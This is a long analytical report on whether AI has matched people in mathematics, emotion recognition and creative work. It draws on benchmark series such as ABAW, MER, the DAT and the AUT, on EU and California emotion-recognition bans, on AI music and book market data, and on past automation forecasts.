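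Most results in the October release took much less computing than the Navier–Stokes result. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, nearly all of them from one agent answering one prompt. If each group answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

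Companies can choose problems that suit their models, so tests by outsiders are useful. In First Proof, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten difficult problems. Between them, four AI systems received passing grades on seven of the ten, Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

Training can use the same check. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward when it succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Gukov compares the problems his team studies to a scrambled Rubik's Cube, where you cannot tell whether you are on the right path until the end. Their program learned long, unexpected sequences of moves, and Gukov contrasts these "outliers" with the typical letters ChatGPT writes. But companies now train LLMs on checkable tasks too, so these models no longer learn only from human text.

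### Why a novel is harder

No program can check whether a novel is good. If a publisher generated 3,000 novels to find one excellent one, and each took eight hours to read, a single reader would need about 12 working years. Different readers would also disagree. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers agreed only slightly more often than chance on which excerpt was better.

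An AI judge would be fast, but training a model on its scores would also teach the model the judge's mistakes. Llama gave every AI story in Tutone and colleagues' study full marks for creativity, so its scores would give a story-writing model no signal for improvement. Rewarding stories for pleasing the most readers could push the model towards familiar plots, which is the tendency the training should correct.

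Some parts of writing are easier to check than others, such as whether a sonnet rhymes or a detective story contradicts itself. A model could learn to get these right the same way it learns mathematics, but a consistent detective story can still be dull.

Results in experimental science are harder to check than mathematical proofs but easier to judge than fiction. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physics relies on experiments to decide between theories that are all mathematically possible, and that one OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without reaching a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even good evidence can mislead for a long time. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately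 than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred model. A training method that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model.

### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

People posed the problem in every mathematical case above, and choosing a good problem is part of creative work. Mathematicians use the word "taste" for the ability to tell which questions and techniques are promising.

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better one in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, then compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that people would match them 77% of the time.

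With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. Since this was the best score among several models, it is only weak evidence of any ability. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Models had become much better at proving theorems in the meantime, but their scores on this test had not improved.

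The labels record which proposals experts preferred, not which ones led to useful research, so a model could be marked down for a correct choice if the experts were wrong. This is unlikely to explain scores near chance, because a model with good judgement would still match the experts' choices in the clearest cases.

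## Emotion recognition and AI-made works in everyday use

Companies that buy emotion recognition software and people who stream AI-made songs can't test these products the way a computer can check a proof. What they buy, use and abandon is still evidence, and it comes from conditions that laboratories usually leave out, such as noisy rooms, distracted listeners and customers spending their own money. But there is no controlled comparison in which a person and a machine do the same job, and vendors choose which figures to publish.

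### Where companies use emotion recognition

第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes the products on show at an AI conference in July 2026. Together with German reporting on hiring software in *Artikel-5-Verbote*, it covers the main uses:

- In call centres, software estimates from a caller's voice how the conversation is going.
- Carmakers want the cabin to respond to the mood of the people inside.
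- In hiring, video interview platforms have analysed applicants' fleeting expressions and given them "enthusiasm scores".
- In teaching, an AI tutor listens to how a student speaks and changes its wording and pace.
- Companion robots, toys, earphones and a ring that tracks emotional health adapt to their owner's state.

There seem to be no public, independent figures for how accurate any of these products are in everyday use. The reporter at the conference noticed that background noise and people's passing moods made the systems less stable and accurate, but gave no numbers. The closest substitute is the 2020 laboratory test in which eight commercial face-reading programs did worse than people. Those programs are now old, and they were tested on video clips rather than customers.

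The accuracy of emotion recognition is hard to measure in everyday use because companies rarely know what their customers felt. A call centre could ask callers afterwards, but the angriest may have hung up. It could count complaints instead, but complaints also fall when supervisors start paying more attention.

A company can also have good reason to buy a system that is much worse than a person at recognising emotion, because the system can check every case. Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls a day, 500 of them from furious customers, and its supervisors have time to listen to 100. If they choose at random, they will hear about 5 furious callers. Software that catches only 40% of the furious callers and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 1,150 calls, 200 of them correctly. Supervisors who listened to 100 of the flagged calls would hear about 17 furious callers.

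### Products that companies withdrew

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering emotion recognition in its Face API, a face analysis service that other companies build into their products. The feature closed to new customers at once, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the difficulty of generalising the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and groups of people.

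The withdrawal is weak evidence about accuracy. Microsoft's statement gives no error rates. The company retired estimates of age, hair and makeup at the same time, partly because customers could use such features to stereotype people or deny them services. Microsoft also kept the technology for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* cautions that Microsoft was referring to open-ended access for outside customers.

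In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to recognise the emotions of customers and employees, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in their voices.

### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as faces, voices or gestures. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret both settings broadly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, work includes hiring, and education includes admissions at every level. Forsal.pl's *AI odrzuciło twoje CV?*, a Polish guide for employers, says the ban also covers probation periods.

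The table gives examples from the guidelines and from legal commentary, including CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* and Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?*.

| Banned | Not covered by the ban |
|---|---|
| Analysing the voices of call-centre staff | Analysing the voices of their customers |
| Judging from a video interview whether an applicant is stressed | Inferring emotions from written text |
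| Tracking shop workers' satisfaction by camera | Detecting tiredness in a pilot or driver |
| Monitoring employees' faces for signs of burnout | Using a certified medical device for therapy |

The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission reads both narrowly. The medical exception does not cover monitoring general wellbeing, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property. The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach human resources and don't affect the person's job.

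The ban's wording mentions emotions but not intentions, so it might not cover a system that predicts from employees' faces who is about to resign. The Dutch data protection authority, however, reads the ban as covering intentions too.

Emotion recognition from biometric data remains legal in most other settings, where the Act classes it as high-risk. Companies do not have to meet the full obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Police may also use emotion recognition. Bouchagiar explains in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* that the European Parliament had proposed an unconditional ban for law enforcement, but the final law did not include it.

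Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue. But *Emotionserkennung verboten*, a German article from May 2026, reports that start-ups were still selling banned tools to employers and that regulators had not yet taken up their first cases. No fine under the emotion ban seems to have become public since then. The EU added to its list of prohibited practices on 2 December 2026, but the additions concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

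A similar California law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions, except to ensure safety (Hunton, *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring*, 2026). The law counts tools that collect employees' communications, so it appears to cover emotions inferred from emails, which the EU ban leaves out. Its penalties are much smaller than the EU's, at up to $500 per violation.

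### Would the ban make sense if the systems worked?

The AI Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by describing emotion recognition as unreliable and hard to generalise across people and situations, which fits the evidence that expressions are a weak guide to feelings. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can't easily refuse. Better technology could remove the scientific objection but not the one about power.

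The call-centre example suggests that power mattered more to the lawmakers than scientific doubt. The science is equally doubtful for employees and customers, yet the ban protects only employees. But the Act does not apply this reasoning consistently, because the ban does not cover police, who have more power over a suspect than a manager has over an employee.

Alexandra Prégent, a researcher at Leiden University, asks in her dissertation what would go wrong if emotion recognition systems never made mistakes. RBC-Ukraine's *Емоційний контроль на роботі та у житті* summarises one of her scenarios. A surgeon arrives for a difficult operation, and the system correctly detects distress. The hospital takes the surgeon off the case, and the surgeon has to explain a painful divorce to an employer before working again.

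Part of the harm in this story still comes from the hospital's mistaken assumption that a distressed surgeon will operate badly. An accurate emotion reading can be a poor guide to how someone will do their job. Even if distress did predict surgical errors, the surgeon would still lose privacy, and the hospital would have to weigh that loss against the patient's safety.

### AI-made music

The best public figures on AI-made music come from Deezer, which has run a detector on new uploads since January 2025. In early 2025 it found about 18,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 18% of the total. *Daily deliveries keep increasing* (Simpson, 2026) reports that this had risen to 75,000 a day, or 44%, by April 2026. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 a day in June, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

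By these numbers, Deezer received about 82,000 non-AI tracks a day in early 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026. AI music has therefore added to human music rather than replacing it.

AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

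The fraud is profitable because many services divide royalties by each artist's share of total streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Someone can upload thousands of songs and have bots play them. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* describes a North Carolina man who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

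Deezer's figures probably understate how much people would listen to AI music if it were recommended like other music, because the company keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Other services may not exclude them. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October, nearly 57% already had at least one AI-generated track in their music libraries (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

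In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had no AI songs in their libraries. The survey and the library data cover different people, but together they suggest that many listeners keep AI songs without knowing it. The data don't show that those listeners like AI songs as much as human ones, because the count includes anyone with even one AI track in a library of thousands.

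All these figures depend on Deezer's detector, which the company also sells. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Errors that small would barely change the shares, but new music generators could raise the error rates.

### AI-written books

AI-written books are harder to count, because authors can use AI for anything from one sentence to a whole novel. The Week's *When bots write books* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study of books on Amazon, which detected AI writing in roughly half of the 2025 titles, up from 23% of those from 2023. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that such estimates depend on detectors whose accuracy varies with how the text was produced.

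*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) links AI use to sales. The researchers took 14,419 self-published novels and other fiction in English that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and ran the full texts through Pangram, the AI detector from their experiment with trained writers. The table gives percentages, and the last column covers the best-selling 5% of the books.

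| AI text in the book | Books | Sales | Revenue | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None detected | 62.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 17 |
| More than 25% | 20 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 10 |

The average book without AI text sold almost twice as many copies as the average book with a lot of it, and earned about twice as much. Books with a little AI text did about as well as expected from their share of all books, perhaps because many of their authors used AI only to polish their own writing.

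Xataka's *Los libros escritos con IA están inundando Amazon* (2026) reports that books with a lot of AI text rose from almost none to more than 30% of the new arrivals in each genre's top 25 in just over three years. But over the same period, the number of titles grew 38-fold while revenue grew ninefold, so the average title earned about a quarter as much. Authors who used no AI also earned less per book in seven of eight genres in 2025 than in 2023.

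These comparisons cannot show how good the AI text is. People who generate whole novels may spend less on covers and advertising, or have fewer loyal readers, which would lower their sales regardless of the quality of the writing. The study also leaves out traditional publishers, whose editors reject most of what they receive.

### Why popularity is weak evidence of parity

A book with a lot of AI text earns about half as much as one without, but an author who can produce three of them in the time one novel takes still earns more in total. The number of AI books can therefore keep growing even if readers prefer human ones. Low sales don't prove that AI works are worse, because platforms hide some of them and many people rate works lower when they are labelled as AI-made.

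With so many AI tracks being released, a few also become hits. In 2026 "Rubberz", a song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* calls it the first fully AI-generated track on that chart. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, Deezer would receive about 33 million in a year, and if one in ten million became a hit, that would be about three hits. Deezer receives a similar number of human tracks, and several hundred songs enter the Hot 100 each year, almost all of them human-made.

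Fenix Flexin denied for months that his song "Rubberz" was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) describes how the producer Medasin reproduced its vocal style with the music generator Treblo and found the program's former name in one of the song's file names. Fenix Flexin then admitted that AI had played a part, but said it had nothing to do with the recording. His existing audience and the publicity from the dispute may also have helped the song.

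Smaller charts are even weaker evidence. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) reports that "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads in 2025. An AI song also reached number one on the American iTunes chart in April 2026. Most people now stream music, so a song may need few sales to top a download chart, and Simpson notes that nobody knows how many copies the iTunes song sold.

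Prizes have the advantage that experts award them, but those won with AI usually reward a person's work as well as the AI's. Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with a picture he made in the image generator Midjourney, after writing hundreds of prompts. Some prizes exclude purely AI-made work. The Grammy Awards, for example, require meaningful human authorship, so the lack of a fully AI-generated winner doesn't show whether such music is good.

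Publishers' decisions could be better evidence, because editors read closely and risk their employers' money. In 2026 a Macmillan imprint dropped a crime novel for which it had agreed to pay more than $2 million, after its author's agents raised concerns about AI. Fourteen publishers had bid for the book. If an AI model had written it, the bids would be strong evidence that the model's prose can satisfy professionals, but the author says he used AI only for research.

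## Whether the gaps have narrowed since 2023

Sales and streams are a poor guide to whether AI is catching up with people, because they also depend on prices, recommendations and the number of works on offer. Test scores would be a better guide if researchers gave the same test to each new generation of models, but few have done so. In the best available series of repeated tests, scores for tracking emotion in video and for listing unrelated words have stopped rising. Models from different companies have also started to give more similar answers to creative questions.

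### What a valid trend needs

To tell whether a gap has narrowed, researchers need to keep the test, scoring method and human baseline the same while the models change. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task (DAT). Cropley (2023) found that its answers beat 82.5% of people on average, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2026) reported 72%. Ordered by publication date, these results would make GPT-4 seem to get worse relative to people. But the studies used different samples of people or different model settings, so the apparent decline doesn't measure progress in AI.

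Even a sound 2026 paper about what AI cannot do may describe models that their makers have since replaced several times, because testing, writing and peer review take months or years. The 72% figure appeared in 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Han and colleagues published their benchmark of emotion in video clips in December 2025, and the models they tested included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

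A change of scoring method can also look like a change in ability. In the ABAW (Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild) competitions, teams build programs to interpret people's behaviour on video, and one task is to detect whether someone is hesitant or ambivalent. The organisers publish the score of a simple reference program for teams to beat. The reference score was 0.70 in 2025 (ABAW, 2025), then 0.343 and 0.283 in the two competitions held in 2026 (*HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge*, 2026).

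Scores for noticing hesitation fell by about half between 2025 and 2026, but programs did not become half as good at it. The 2025 score judged every frame and gave more weight to the more common answer, while the 2026 scores judged whole videos and weighted both answers equally. The reference program also changed, most recently to Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose video model with no training on the task.

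Harder tasks have the same effect. MER, another yearly competition, began in 2023 with a short list of basic emotions. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks added since. In 2024 teams could name any emotion, in 2025 they also had to describe the evidence for it, and in 2026 they had to recognise the emotion of the listener in a conversation, not the speaker.

The organisers trained models on 9,395 clips of speakers, then tested them on other clips of speakers and on 574 clips of listeners. The table gives weighted F1 scores, in which common emotions count for more.

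| What the model received | Speakers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72.8 | 35.7 |
| Words | 54.1 | 33.7 |
| Picture | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| All three | 80.9 | 57.4 |

Adding sound and words to the visual input did not raise the score on listener clips, because both come from someone else. Comparing a speaker score from one year with a listener score from the next would show a drop of more than 20 points, even though the models were the same.

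MER's organisers also replace the test clips every year. The task of naming any emotion had 200 test clips in 2024, 1,200 in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. The organisers added the 2025 test clips to the 2026 training data, so those clips are no longer a fair test of models trained on them.

The new labels may also penalise progress. Lian and colleagues took the candidate labels for the 2026 clips from the best entries of 2025, and annotators then chose among them. If annotators could not add emotions of their own, a newer model that detected an emotion the 2025 systems had missed would score lower for it.

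### Emotion recognition competitions

ABAW's main task comes closest to a valid series. Teams estimate valence and arousal in every frame of videos from the Aff-Wild2 collection, which shows 584 people in everyday settings. Four experts rated valence and arousal from −1 to 1. The 2024 and 2026 competitions divided the same number of videos in the same way, with 162 in the test set, and kept the test labels secret.

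The score, called the concordance correlation coefficient, measures how closely a program's ratings follow the experts':

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here x stands for the experts' ratings and y for the program's, ρ is the correlation between them, σ is the standard deviation and μ is the average. A perfect match scores 1. If a program's ratings are always 0.3 higher than the experts', and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ordinary correlation would be 1, but this score would be 0.18 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.67.

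The table combines results from *The 6th Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild (ABAW) Competition* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2024) and *From Affect to Complex Behavior* (Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2026). HSEmotion, a Russian team, entered in both years.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Second place | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Third place | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| HSEmotion | 0.52 | 0.52 |
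| Reference program | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Scores did not rise in two years. Progress seems to have come earlier. *Analysing Affective Behavior in the First ABAW 2020 Competition* (2020) reports a winning score of 0.447, although on an earlier version of the videos.

The top score probably fell slightly because of who entered. The 2024 winner, a laboratory of the Chinese games company NetEase, had pre-trained its model on a large collection of faces and was not among the top four in 2026. The 2026 winner used Qwen3-VL, a newer general-purpose model from Alibaba, to interpret people's behaviour, but did not beat the 2024 score. The leading AI companies might do better than these teams if they tried.

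Results on a related task, sorting each frame into one of eight categories of expression, support the same conclusion but are less reliable. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (Savchenko and Tsypliakova, 2026) lists F1 scores on a fixed set of 70 videos: 55.6 for the 2024 winner's method, 44.6 for the 2025 winner's and 47.4 for the paper's own 2026 entry. However, teams can see the labels for these videos and adjust their programs to fit them. The 2026 entry, which came second that year, fell to 38.6 on the secret test videos. In 2025 the runner-up had scored higher than the winner on the videos with visible labels.

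Neither series measures the gap between programs and people, because the leaderboards include only programs. If one expert's ratings typically agreed with the others' at about 0.65, the best programs would already have matched an expert in 2024, and further progress would be hard to detect. If experts agreed at 0.9, the programs would still be far behind.

Scores from the 2024 and 2025 competitions for recognising emotion in podcast speech are not directly comparable. *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (2024) and *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) both describe a secret test set called "test-3", but the two sets come from different versions of the MSP-Podcast collection. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) reports 2,347 test clips, while *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition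 with Multi-Task Learning and Dynamic Feature Fusion* (2025) reports 3,200. The 2025 rules also let teams train on the validation clips, which one team expected to add at least one or two points.

General-purpose models may be improving. On CogEmo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna was about five points more accurate than the older GPT-5.2 when both were tested without sound. But nobody has published a human score for that benchmark either.

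The tests with human scores, such as the written tests, the photographs of eyes and the silent gestures, each have results for only one generation of models. Researchers could easily start tracking progress by repeating Piterman and colleagues' gesture and voice test, which has only 78 clips, on newer models. The written tests are less suitable because models already averaged 81% on them in January 2025, which leaves little room to improve.

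### Have creativity scores peaked?

Haase and colleagues asked this question directly in early 2025. Each of their 14 models took the DAT 100 times with each of two prompts, one of which named the test. The test's official website scored the answers, which the researchers compared with those of 8,907 people. On the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), they compared the models with 151 people.

The table shows the average percentage of people that each model beat, for six of the models. The AUT figures are for a prompt that asked for creative rather than practical ideas.

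| Model | DAT, test named | DAT, test not named | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 37 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 71 | 69 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 27 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 49 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 75 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 79 | 71 |

Haase and colleagues concluded that AI creativity had not increased in 18 to 24 months. Their main evidence is that GPT-4 scored higher than 82.5% of people on the DAT in 2023, while GPT-4o scored higher than only 43% in February 2025. GPT-4o's raw score was also lower, at 77.3 compared with the 84.6 that Hubert and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

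This comparison makes the trend look worse than it was, because GPT-4o was far from the best model of early 2025 on this test. Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 82, about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier, so the best DAT performance was flat.

Differences in prompts could hide a moderate rise or fall in scores. Naming the test in the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 49 to 78, more than most changes between successive model generations. The 2023 studies used their own prompts and settings, so their results are only roughly comparable with those from 2025.

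A company's newer models did not consistently score higher than its older ones. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 32 points on the DAT but scored 8 points lower on the AUT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both tests, but by only one point on the AUT.

The AUT result is weaker evidence of a peak than the paper's conclusion suggests. GPT-4's answers had an average originality score of 3.22 in March 2023, and the comparable average in 2025 was 3.67. The difference was large (1.41 standard deviations) but not statistically significant (p = 0.059). The reported statistics fit a comparison of only five scores from each year, one per object. A sample that small can easily miss a real improvement, so originality on the AUT may well have risen.

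The study gives no 2023 figure to compare with the 0.28% of models' answers on the Alternative Uses Task that reached the level of the top tenth of people, so we cannot tell whether models have come closer to the most creative people.

Later studies have not continued the series. Nakajima and colleagues ran the DAT on newer models but calculated the distances between words with a different language model. The old and new scoring methods ranked answers similarly (correlation 0.73), but their scores are not on the same scale. Zhuo and colleagues included 2026 models such as GPT-5.4, but they counted all ten words instead of seven and studied the effect of a model's size, not its age. AlienBench tested models from late 2026 on a new task with no earlier results.

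Reviewers of this research disagree about the direction of change. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLMs' divergent thinking improved over time, but also calls the comparisons with people contradictory, probably because the methods differ. A convincing answer would require giving Haase and colleagues' exact prompts to the models of late 2026, which would be easy because their data and analysis code are public.

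### Models' answers are becoming more alike

The longest series on creativity compares models with each other. Patel and colleagues tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Because they ran every model themselves, with the same prompts and settings, the study avoids most of the problems that affect comparisons between papers. It had five steps:

1. Each model answered two sets of prompts once. One was the AUT with ten objects. The other was Infinity-Chat100, a collection of 100 open-ended requests based on what people really ask chatbots.
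2. A small language model turned each answer into a vector. For the AUT, a model's whole list of uses for an object counted as one answer.
3. The researchers sorted the models by release date into nine periods. Each period covered three months in which companies had released models, so the early periods lasted longer than the recent ones.
4. Within each period, they compared models from different companies. They calculated the distance between two answers to the same prompt in the same way as the DAT's distance between two words, and averaged it over all the prompts.
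5. They fitted a straight line to the distances across the nine periods.

On the AUT, the average distance between companies' models fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. The fitted line fell by 0.0139 per period, or 0.11 over the eight steps from the first period to the ninth. On the everyday prompts, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, and most of the decline came after the start of 2025.

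Companies that release many models could distort such an average, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each company in each period. The line sloped downwards every time on both sets of prompts. The result does not depend on which model represents a company, but this check cannot rule out other explanations.

The authors call their analysis preliminary and list several limits:

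- Models may be related in hidden ways. One company may have trained its model on another's outputs, or both may have used the same data or training methods.
- One answer per prompt gives only a rough picture of what a model might write.
- Some of the everyday prompts overlap. For example, two ask about the film *Zootopia*.
- The study does not account for the user's influence on how varied the answers are.
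- The researchers did not test whether the result holds for different prompt wording, answer lengths or model sizes.

Answer length could matter most. If newer models write longer lists of uses for a brick, two lists are more likely to overlap even if the models are no less inventive. The language model used to measure the distances also processes only the first 256 tokens of a text by default, so the distances between long answers may depend mostly on their openings, which are now similar across many chatbots.

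The much larger fall on the AUT may be partly because the test is so common in AI research that, as Haase and colleagues suggest, it may be overrepresented in training data. Newer models have had more opportunity to learn the same published answers. The everyday prompts are a better guide to what users experience, and the distance there fell by about 5% in more than three years. That is a small change, though it may matter if it continues.

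### Convergence is not distance from people

The study by Patel and colleagues included no people, so its data are not enough to support their interpretation that LLMs are becoming less creative. Models can become more alike while each one moves closer to people, further from them or neither.

Models can score higher on the AUT even as their answers become more alike, because the test scores each test-taker separately. Suppose ten models in 2023 each suggested a different use for a brick, and one person in five would have thought of each use. If all ten suggested the same use in 2026, and only one person in a thousand would have thought of it, every model's score would have improved, although the group produced one idea instead of ten.

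Patel and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs' answers were more alike than people's. If that was true and models' answers have converged further since, the gap in variety has probably widened. To confirm this, researchers would need to use the same method to measure the distance between people's answers to the same prompts.

### The state of each gap

In the table, "closed" means AI models score at least as high as the human group listed, and "not measurable" means there are no comparable results from two dates or no human score. The DAT percentiles come from studies that used different prompts.

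The last two rows use evidence from mathematics and AI research. The test of choosing between research proposals uses the same questions over time, though there are only 92 of them. The row on proofs has no fixed test, but problems that experts failed to solve for decades are a demanding human baseline. The choice of problems cannot explain so large a change within a year.

| Ability | Human baseline | Earliest figure | Latest comparable figure | Verdict |
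|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering written questions about emotion | Average adults, 56% | 81% (January 2025) | None | Closed by 2025 |
| Reading emotion from photographs of eyes | Average adults | GPT-4o scored higher (2024) | None | Closed by 2024 |
| Reading emotion from gestures | Volunteers, 77% | 71% (early 2025) | None | Not measurable |
| Tracking emotion in everyday video | None | 0.67 (2024) | 0.62 (2026) | Programs flat, gap not measurable |
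| Recognising emotion in podcast speech | None | Test changed | Test changed | Not measurable |
| Listing unrelated words (DAT) | Average person, 50th percentile | 82.5th percentile (2023) | 82nd percentile (February 2025) | Closed by 2023, then flat |
| Unusual uses (AUT), average answer | Average person | Originality of 3.22 (March 2023) | 3.67 (March 2025) | Closed, possibly still improving |
| Unusual uses (AUT), best answers | Top tenth of people | 0.28% reached that level (March 2025) | None | Not measurable |
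| Variety across many answers | Variety among people | Distance between models of 0.50 (2023) | Below 0.40 (2026) | Probably widening |
| Short fiction in a famous author's style | Trained writers | Judges chose AI 27% of the time, or 58% after fine-tuning (2024 models) | None | Not measurable |
| Choosing promising research proposals | Experts, about 77% | 60% (August 2026) | Near 50% or below (November 2026) | Flat |
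| Proving open conjectures | Professional mathematicians | None of GPT-5's ten announced solutions was new (October 2025) | Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP (late 2026) | Closing fast, without a fixed test |

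## Past forecasts about emotional and creative ability

Forecasters estimated when AI would match people's creativity and emotional understanding long before anyone measured the gaps. The best-known forecast is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated which jobs computers could take over. They named three obstacles to automation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and handling objects in cluttered or unpredictable places.

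Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US government database that rates what each occupation requires. With other machine learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and nine O*NET ratings, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. About 47% of American workers had jobs with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought computers might take over these jobs within a decade or two.

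"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) rated most creative and social occupations as safe from automation, but these ratings largely reflected the researchers' own opinion. Its model learned only from their judgements of 70 occupations, which it extended to 632 others.

Some forecasters thought creativity was hard to automate because nobody could state what makes a work good precisely enough for a program to use. LLMs got around this by learning from examples and people's ratings instead of a written definition. But the obstacle has not disappeared, because no program can check whether a novel is good.

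Frey and Osborne wrote that recognising natural human emotion in real time was a challenging problem, and that responding to it intelligently was harder still. Evidence since then suggests that recognition is the harder task for AI. People rated supportive messages from AI models at least as highly as human ones, while models still did badly on short videos of people's faces.

The two researchers revisited the question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal* (2024). They accepted that AI could now handle many social tasks on a screen, but argued that meeting in person would remain valuable and hard to replace. Their argument now depends on what people want rather than on what machines can do. The experiments in which participants rated AI replies higher but chose human ones more often give it some support.

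### McKinsey's dates for human-level ability

In 2017, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated when AI would match the median person in specific abilities used at work. It revised these estimates in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* charts and describes both sets of dates, which the table shows approximately.

| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
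|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |

Sensing means identifying a person's emotional state, so it is the closest of the three to emotion recognition. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from that state and choosing a response. Output means expressing the response suitably.

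The dates are expert opinion. For the 2017 estimates, McKinsey interviewed specialists from industry and universities and looked at how quickly the technology had been improving. For the 2023 estimates, it surveyed experts in generative AI. Neither set of estimates included a test for when AI had reached the stated level, so people can disagree about whether a date was right.

McKinsey's estimate for creativity was 2023, the year it was published, so it was a judgement about the present. The same chart put another ability, generating new patterns and categories, at around 2020, which had already passed. The creativity estimate was reasonable for the average person, since GPT-4 outscored most people on tests of divergent thinking in 2023. But the chart was about work, which those tests barely resemble.

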